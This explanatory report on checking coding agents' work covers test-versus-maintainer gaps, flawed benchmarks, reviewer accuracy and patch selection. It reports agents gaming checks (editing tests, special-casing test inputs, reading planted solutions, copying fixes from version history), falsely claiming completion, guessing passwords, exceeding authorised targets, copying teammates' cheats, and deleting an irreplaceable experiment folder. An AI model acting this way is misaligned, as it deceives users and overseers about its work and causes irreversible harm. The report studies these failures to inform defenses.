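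A proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus short proof that Lean displayed as correct in versions up to 4.33.1. The developers have fixed the bug. Such bugs are rare compared with wrong specifications, and one fix to the checker protects every program that uses it.

### Passing the tests and being acceptable

Automated tests do little to measure whether code is readable, follows a project's conventions and will be easy to modify later. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care about these qualities, so code that does exactly what was asked may still be unsuitable.

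In March 2026, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* measured the difference between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 bug reports. Five models wrote the changes, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of these. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

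The models' scores on the automated tests averaged 35 percentage points above the share of tasks on which maintainers would have accepted their work. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided their approval rates by 68%, which reduced the gap to 24 points. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported bug.

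These rates probably overstate the problem for a team using agents today. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and the agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally respond to review comments. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the objections. The comparison also favors the human changes, because they had already been through one round of review. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' approval rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is smaller and not statistically significant when only the leading model of each period is counted.

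Tests also reject correct code. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 49 tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

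METR assumed that the benchmark seldom rejects good work, partly because its maintainers found this in only one of the 27 bug reports they checked. A sample that small can't rule out a rate of nearly one in five, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. If the tests reject more good work than METR assumed, the true gap between test scores and maintainers' approval is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

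A model can also pass a flawed test because it remembers the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

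It later withdrew that recommendation as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review found it in 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of its tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

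## Do agents pass the checks without doing the work?

Because agents usually keep working until their tests pass, the errors that reach the user are mostly ones those tests cannot catch. Suppose each attempt is right 60% of the time, wrong in a way the tests detect 36% of the time, and wrong in a way they miss 4% of the time. If the agent tries again after every failure, with the same odds each time, it eventually passes every task, but about 6% of the passing solutions are wrong.

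In general, if p is the chance that an attempt is right and m is the chance that it is wrong but passes, the share of passes that are wrong is

m / (p + m)

A pass is therefore weaker evidence of correct work on harder tasks. With m still at 4%, half of the passes are wrong on a task the agent gets right only 4% of the time, and all are wrong on an impossible task. Real retries also aren't random, because the agent reads the error message and changes the code until the message disappears, which can raise m as well as p.

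Training applies the same pressure, because developers reward models for passing automated checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes training tasks that began at a login screen but gave the model no password. Some of these tasks rewarded the model for guessing one, and it also guessed passwords in other computer tasks. Anthropic then audited its computer-use training environments and found that about half either rewarded such tricks or made them possible.

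### Errors, false reports and cheating

An agent that writes the wrong ladder formula and a test that checks for the same wrong number has made an honest mistake, because nothing in its run shows that the code is wrong.

An agent makes a false report when it claims more than it has established. In a real session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer tried the feature, it failed with a database error because a column was missing.

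Reward hacking means passing a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave GPT-5 a test for the web framework Django that required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a class that counts as equal to any string, so both comparisons passed.

Honest errors and false reports can look the same to the user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* distinguishes them by whether the agent's own logs and tool outputs contained accurate information that its report left out, which avoids guessing whether the agent meant to deceive. In *AgentSWE* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but it had never run the final version.

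### How often is a report of success false?

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the database. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, eight models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 falsely claimed success in 45–48% of their failed airline and retail tasks. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. A second party who can check the result may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain that had one, and it differed in other ways. Across all three domains, the share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Most tasks succeeded, so false claims appeared in about 6% of all runs.

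Advani also reports that coding agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated email, payment and shopping apps, declared success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they explicitly declared either success or failure. The figure covers two agent designs running old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which has more recent evidence from software projects, agents gave a clean report on 52% of failed steps, meaning they reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. They also gave a clean report on 73% of the steps that passed. If half of all steps succeed, a clean report therefore raises the chance of success only from 50% to 58%. The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

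Anthropic measured a much lower rate in training. A classifier found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6 in the same environments. The 52% figure is higher mainly because *Multi-step SWE* counts every failure the agent didn't mention, including honest errors, as a share of failed steps, while Anthropic counts only clear contradictions, as a share of all episodes. Most silent misses are therefore probably honest errors, although the studies also used different tasks.

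An agent's admission of failure is more trustworthy than its claim of completion. In *AgentSWE*, the run records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The records did not support nine reports, all of which had claimed completion.

### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

On ordinary tasks, cheating is hard to measure because a cheat and a correct solution both pass. Zhong and colleagues made it impossible to pass honestly. They took problems from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the one-off version, a test expects a wrong value. In the conflicting version, two tests demand different results for the same input. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and to stop if a test was flawed, so p is zero and any pass is a cheat.

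GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted how often it was called so it could return a different result the second time.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four newer models on the same benchmark: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another cheating benchmark. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what tempted the models to cheat and what instructions they were given.

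Roth and colleagues' benchmark puts a folder containing the solution and the grading tests into each of 89 command-line tasks and records whether the agent opens those files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them, so some of this was arguably reasonable exploration. Claude Opus 5 told the user in one final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them.

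### Do newer models cheat less?

On SWE-bench Pro, agents could often find the developers' fix in the project's version history. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents at Scale AI had passed the benchmark's tasks. Language-model judges confirmed that an agent had cheated only if the record showed how the cheat worked, that the agent chose it knowingly, and that it affected the grade.

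| Developer | Earlier model | Mid-2026 model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These figures are shares of passed tasks, and a task counts as cheated if the model cheated in at least one attempt. A model that stops cheating may fail the tasks it can't otherwise solve, which removes them from the comparison. This explains little of the fall for Anthropic's models, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed. A change in settings could explain more, because the researchers did not ensure that the models had equal access to the version history or the internet, and most of the decline was in copying from the version history.

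The rates also matter more for benchmark scores than for everyday work, because when a company asks for a new feature, the project's history usually contains no finished version to copy.

Other evidence on the newest models is similar. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did, according to the *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of agentic coding episodes in training, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. But it still tried to get answers from outside the task's materials in roughly a fifth of a comparable set of episodes, so the low figure is partly due to environments that block or don't reward such attempts.

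Some of the decline could be because cheating has become harder to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Judges who need evidence of intent might therefore confirm fewer cheats. This is unlikely to explain the fall from 71 tasks to none on SWE-bench Pro, because the command an agent runs to read an old fix stays in the record.

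### Cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench puzzle with a faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to abort if the task was impossible.

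Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, where code that had passed the visible tests was marked as accepted. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat accounts for only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that statement by itself led 44% of agents working alone to cheat. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

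Catching a cheat afterwards gave limited protection against later agents copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it. An AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and also learn the method from the record. Every correct solution fails the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to pass.

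Agents who can read each other's work are therefore not independent safeguards. If three agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all three would cheat about once in 2,900 tasks. If the second and third each see an accepted cheat and follow it 94% of the time, all three cheat on about 6% of tasks, nearly as often as one agent alone. (Agents can also make the same honest mistake without any contact.)

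The influence seems to come mostly from the conversation itself. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A team can therefore remove much of the risk by giving each agent a separate copy of the project and a new conversation. Warnings from an honest teammate also work better before a cheat has been marked as accepted. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

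Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. This may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. Vaid's *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Protecting the check

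The simplest countermeasures change the instructions or give the agent an honest way out.

| Change | Model and task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting repository tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Option to call for a human | GPT-5, conflicting repository tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to call for a human | o3, conflicting repository tasks | 49% | 12% |
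| General warning not to exploit flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol, planted solutions | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| Warning about an unnamed information leak | GPT-5.6 Sol, planted solutions | 34.5% | 5.7% |

The first four rows come from Zhong and colleagues and the last two from Roth and colleagues. Calling for a human ended the run immediately. Having that option only slightly lowered performance on normal tasks, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the OpenAI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the planted files in 59.8% of tasks after the general warning, more often than with no warning, and still opened them in 16.3% when told not to read the folder containing them.

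Restricting access to the tests doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks. Read-only access restored the lost performance and stopped the test edits that Claude models relied on, but agents could still write code to recognise a particular test. A team can combine the two methods by giving the agent read-only access to some tests and keeping others hidden for a separate grader.

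The grader should run its own copy of the tests on the files the agent delivers. *Truthgate* (2026) does this and also logs every file the agent writes. In a pilot with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the agent hid no failures in 36 runs on impossible tasks, so the pilot can't show how well the log deters lying. It did show that the log can be misleading unless it is read with the agent's report. In nine runs, the agent edited a contradictory test and claimed to be done, which looks dishonest in the log, but its report disclosed the edit.

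An agent may still find the answer after one copy is hidden. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI sealed the version history in one SWE-bench Pro task and confirmed that the recorded cheat no longer worked. They then ran new agents on the task, and in one of seven attempts the agent found another copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment.

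## Can another model, or a person, review the work?

Hidden tests only help if someone writes them, but a reviewer needs only the request and the code. A team can therefore ask for a review of any change, including one with faults that no test covers.

### What a reviewer sees and does

In the cheapest kind of model review, the model sees only a diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. A careful reviewer could spot the wrong ladder formula from the diff. But if the function is correct and another file passes it the height and the step in the wrong order, the reviewer needs the whole repository to notice the mistake. It also needs the specification to judge whether the code does what the user asked, and a way to run the code to test its suspicions. Some reviewers also get the record of the agent's run, which can show that the agent never ran the final version of its code.

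*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's comparison of some of these arrangements. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

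Results also depend on whether the reviewer scores a change, comments on it, or blocks it. Scores can help choose among several attempts. A wrong comment takes up a few minutes of the author's time, while a wrong block holds up correct work. Anthropic's *Code Review* page describes a product designed to limit both problems. Several agents examine the change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem, and a further step tests their findings against the code's actual behavior before posting any.

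Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for when a comment is worth posting. If q is the chance that the comment is right, S the cost it saves when right, V the cost of checking it and F the extra damage of a false alarm, the expected benefit is

qS − V − (1 − q)F

The comment is worth posting when q is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that would save an hour needs more than a 21% chance of being right, but one that would save six minutes needs a 94% chance. OpenAI therefore tuned its reviewer to make fewer, more reliable comments, accepting that it would miss more faults.

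### Ten reviewers that could run the code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a reviewer could replace BOBA's hidden tests. They took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations. A reviewer worked in a fresh container, could write and run its own tests, and had up to 60 model calls. It could accept, reject or abstain, and nothing in the version history identified which model wrote the code.

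The reviewers were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The table shows five of the reviewers, and its last two columns apply their error rates to a pipeline in which 10% of submissions are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Accepted work that is wrong | Rejected work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 8.5% | 25% |
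| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 9.2% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 9.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 9.4% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9.7% | 10% |

Of the ten reviewers, seven were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Opus 5.5 was the best at distinguishing correct code from wrong code. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were wrong, it would reject 23 of the wrong ones and about 70 of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would reject 60 of the wrong ones but also more than 500 of the correct ones, so the code it accepted would be wrong almost as often as before review.

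A strict reviewer might help a little by sending the agent back for another look. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment with false alarms, a check that flagged every wrong submission and half of the correct ones raised Astra's chain completion rate by only 4 points. A reviewer like Astra would probably help even less, because it would flag slightly more than half of the correct work and miss 40% of the wrong work.

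Astra rejected the wrong version and accepted the right one in 8.6% of the pairs, and its overall rates imply that it did the reverse in about 7%. In most of the remaining pairs, it must have given both versions the same verdict. Its decisions seem to have depended more on the request than on whether the code was correct.

The reviewers' own tests ran the code in 94–98% of reviews, so being unable to run it doesn't explain these results. But those tests failed the wrong version and passed the right one in only 2–13% of pairs. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and only 30–56% of their test suites passed the developers' correct code. A reviewer that misreads a specification will write tests that match its misreading, as the agent that wrote the code may have done.

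The faults were also unusually hard to find, because the agents had checked their work before submitting it and missed them. Some of the "wrong" code was probably acceptable, since about one in six of BOBA's failures may come from hidden tests that check for more than the specification requires. If so, a perfect reviewer would agree with the hidden tests about 92% of the time, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

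### Why other reviewers look better

Model reviewers often score much higher than 53% in other evaluations. Some give the reviewer better evidence, and some use a measure that makes weak judgment look good. The benchmark by Rahman and colleagues does both. Six models read complete agent runs, including the output of every command, so they could see error messages and failing tests without reproducing them. They had to decide whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, identify the step where it first went wrong.

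Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 score of 88% when judging runs on terminal tasks. F1 combines recall, the share of failed runs that the judge flags, with precision, the share of flagged runs that had failed. But 75% of these runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%, higher than two of the six models. On bug-fixing tasks, where 51% of the runs had failed, such a judge would score 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, at 70%.

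The published precision and recall, combined with the numbers of failed and correct runs, give the judges' false-alarm rates.

| Judge | Bug fixing: failures caught | Bug fixing: correct runs flagged | Terminal: failures caught | Terminal: correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
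| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

If failed and correct runs were equally common, the six judges would be right 57–64% of the time on bug fixing and 59–71% on terminal tasks. That is better than BOBA's 53%, even though the judges are older models, so seeing the whole run may help. But the two benchmarks contain different faults, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the whole run.

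Rahman and colleagues conclude that every judge is biased, either towards false alarms or towards missed failures. The direction can depend on the task. Opus 4.6 missed two-thirds of the bug-fixing failures but flagged half of the correct terminal runs as failures. A team that has measured its reviewer on one kind of work therefore can't assume the same error rates on another.

The judges were much worse at finding where a run went wrong. The best one identified the exact step of the first mistake in 27% of failed bug-fixing runs and 32% of failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time. Scout, a small model that the researchers trained on labeled runs, located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, so training for this task may matter more than general ability.

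Reading the log of a run can also reveal harm that a reviewer looking only at the diff would miss. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, and three-quarters were irreversible. A keyword search missed 77% of them.

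### Should the author review its own work?

A model that misunderstood a request will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews its own code. BOBA's three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of those by other models. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The reviews were blind, so deliberate favoritism can't explain the difference. More likely, a reviewing model tends to accept code that reads the specification the way it would.

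A GPT model was stricter when it reviewed code it had not written, but not much better at telling correct code from wrong code. It rejected about 30 to 36 more of every 100 wrong implementations than when it reviewed its own code, but also 27 to 31 more of every 100 correct ones. Using a separate reviewer therefore removes the author's leniency but does not necessarily make the review more accurate.

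Dastidar's company uses a small specialist model to check spreadsheets edited by Claude Opus 4.6. When the company had Opus check its own edits instead, the number of wrong spreadsheets the system rescued fell from six to two. Dastidar calls this result preliminary, and with only 40 wrong spreadsheets, the difference could easily be chance. It could also be due to the small model's specialist training rather than its independence from the model that made the edits.

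Anthropic reports a larger gain from a separate grader. Osmani writes that in its internal tests on generating structured files, success rose by up to ten points when a grader checked Claude's work against a written list of criteria. The tests compared this with a standard prompting loop, so much of the gain may have come from the list itself.

Some developers also have another company's model review the work. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) went through five weeks of logs and found 51 cases where such a model had reviewed a change after Claude. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded those after checking them against the code.

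These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which accounted for 12 of the 29 cases, and some may have entered the code between the two reviews. There was also no control, such as a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The log is a good reason to try a second model, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from the model being different.

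### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI's reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, run on the same underlying model, so the leniency in BOBA's self-reviews is a concern here too. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

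These figures show how useful people found the comments, but not how many faults remained in the 64% of Codex's changes that drew no comment. Even the 46% is a rough measure of accuracy, because an author may accept a harmless suggestion or fail to act on a good one. BOBA tested the harder task of judging whether the whole implementation was right. A reviewer that commented only when it was sure and missed most of the faults could do well by OpenAI's measures and badly by BOBA's.

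OpenAI came closer to measuring a catch rate by testing the reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a substantial share of them, but did consistently better on human-written code than on code written by Codex. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less time to reason. The test probably overstates the share of faults the reviewer catches in practice, because it includes only problems that someone had already found.

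Anthropic released a review product in March 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev, the share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers had marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Engineers who ignore a wrong finding may not bother to mark it, so the true share of incorrect findings could be higher. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25, which is easier to justify for a change to a payment system than for a one-line fix.

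Better evidence comes from what happened after the code went into use. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that from June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes.

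Review was only one of several safeguards. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reads the diff in a new conversation. More agents then search the change for bugs and vote on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security problems. Any open finding blocks the change. New features reach Anthropic's staff first, and the team can switch them off quickly, which might never count as a revert. Anthropic also released stronger models over the same months, so the fall in reverts can't be credited to review alone.

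Automatic review can also fail to finish. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds overnight, and that a reviewer mostly reviewed code that predated the change. The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink, according to paddo. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a new prompt or model only if it catches more of them. Other teams could copy this, since it measures how often the reviewer catches faults that have caused trouble.

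### How much can people review?

In *Agentic Code Review*, addyo argues that human review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that its code output per engineer tripled in a year, and calls review a bottleneck. If the engineers spent the same total time reviewing as before, each line would get a third of the attention. Wang reports that daily changes to Anthropic's main repository have since risen from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

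Anthropic writes that customers describe the same problem, saying that developers are stretched thin and many changes are skimmed rather than read closely. The company was announcing its own review product at the time, so it had an interest in reporting this problem.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to fairly popular public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed another 23%, and people had visibly taken some part in reviewing the other 16%.

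These figures probably greatly understate how careful people are with agents' work. In projects that had both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human-written ones, so much of the low overall rate comes from which projects the agents were working in. Some changes without a recorded review may also have been reviewed, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything.

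People did comment differently on agents' work. In the projects with both agent and human changes, 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human work. Excluding those instructions and routine commands to other software, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent change and 0.74 per human change. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks", and Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. They measured how much people reviewed, not how many faults the reviewers caught.

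Other evidence suggests that agents' work takes more effort to review when people do engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, though they reported checking both in much the same ways.

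Human review is also imperfect. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes their own projects had previously accepted. Standards may have changed since, but one person's approval is probably a noisy measure of quality.

The Claude Code team tries to reserve human attention for the changes that could do the most harm. A classifier determines whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals. Changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated testing always need human approval, according to paddo, and an agent's approval never counts as a human's.

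The benefit of such a system depends heavily on how well it picks out the risky changes. Suppose people have time to read one change in ten and catch 70% of the serious faults in what they read. If they choose changes at random, they catch 7% of all serious faults. If a classifier selects a tenth of the changes that contains 60% of the serious faults, they catch 42%. The 40% of faults outside that selection are in changes that no person reads, so only the automated checks can catch them.

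## Can several attempts make up for a weaker model?

A team can run the same job several times, in separate copies of the project, and submit the best result. This helps only if at least one attempt is correct and the team can tell which one. Coverage is the chance that a pool of attempts contains a correct one. A selector is the procedure that picks one attempt from the pool without seeing the hidden tests.

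### How coverage grows

If an agent solves a task with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the coverage of k attempts (their pass@k) is

1 − (1 − q)^k

An agent with a 67% chance of success per attempt on every task would produce at least one correct result in eight attempts 99.99% of the time. Real agents fall far short of this because q, the chance of success on a single attempt, varies from task to task. Coverage of a benchmark after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over its tasks, and a task with q = 0 adds nothing to that average however many attempts the agent makes. An agent that never solves 21% of the tasks, and solves each of the others 85% of the time, also has a pass@1 of 67%, but its coverage can never exceed 79%.

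GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, behaves much like this second agent. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran it on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of them, and at least one of eight attempts produced a correct patch (a proposed change to the code) for 79.0%. Sixteen attempts raised this to 79.2%, or one more bug report. This fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

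### Choosing one patch from eight

The selector in this experiment saw the bug report and the eight patches, but no hidden test results. It worked in four steps:

1. Five critics, each a separate call to a language model, read the bug report and one patch, and answer yes or no to whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything. The selector drops any patch that gets no yes votes.
2. A comparator, also a language model, reads the report and two of the remaining patches. It has to guess what the failing test checks, list what each patch changes and note any side effects before it names a winner or declares a tie.
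3. The comparator sees each pair in both orders. A win counts only if the same patch wins both times, so a patch can't win just by coming first.
4. Each patch gets one point for every rival it beats, and the selector submits the patch with the most points.

The submitted patches fixed 76.4% of the bugs. Selection recovered 9.4 of the 12 percentage points between a single attempt and a perfect choice from eight. The comparator was GPT-5.4 nano itself, so the gain did not come from a stronger judge.

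The system still failed to fix 118 bugs. The pool had no correct patch for 105 of them (89%), and the selector overlooked a correct patch for the other 13. A perfect selector would therefore add 2.6 points, and any further gain would require correct patches that this model wasn't producing.

Nearly all of the gain came from the comparisons. Without the critics, the score was 75.8%, or three fewer bugs fixed. Judging a patch on its own seems much harder than comparing two. When Qwen3.6-27B acted as a critic, it approved 94% of the correct patches and 96% of the wrong ones, making it even more lenient than most of the BOBA reviewers. Comparing may be easier because the judge can look at the lines where the two patches differ.

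The same approach worked less well for other models. The table shows results with a simpler selector that used only comparisons and took three votes on each pair.

| Model making the attempts | Average attempt | After selection | Coverage of eight attempts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
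| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

For Gemma, the comparisons did worse than submitting the first attempt every time, which would have scored 61.8%. Submitting the shortest patch would have scored 62.8%, but the same rule did very badly for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scoring 29.4%. A team would have to test a selector on its own agent's attempts before relying on it. Outside programming, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that the comparisons clearly hurt results on a sentence-writing task, lowering the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%.

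### Does voting improve a weak judge?

In theory, a comparator needs to be only slightly better than chance. Suppose it picks the correct patch from a pair with probability ½ + σ, and its votes are independent. The chance that the majority of r votes is wrong is then at most

e^(−2rσ²)

For any σ above zero, this shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate, but it can take many votes. If each vote is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 votes is right 79% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 votes. If each vote is right 55% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 270 votes.

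Extra votes beyond three per pair didn't improve the score. With GPT-5.4 nano's patches, the score was 75.5% with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three, 76.2% with five and 75.9% with fifteen. This is probably because one model's repeated votes on the same two patches are far from independent. If a judge always picks the correct patch in 60% of pairs and always picks the wrong one in the other 40%, the majority of a thousand votes is right 60% of the time, the same as a single vote. Repeating the question averages out random variation in the answers, but it doesn't correct a misreading of the bug report.

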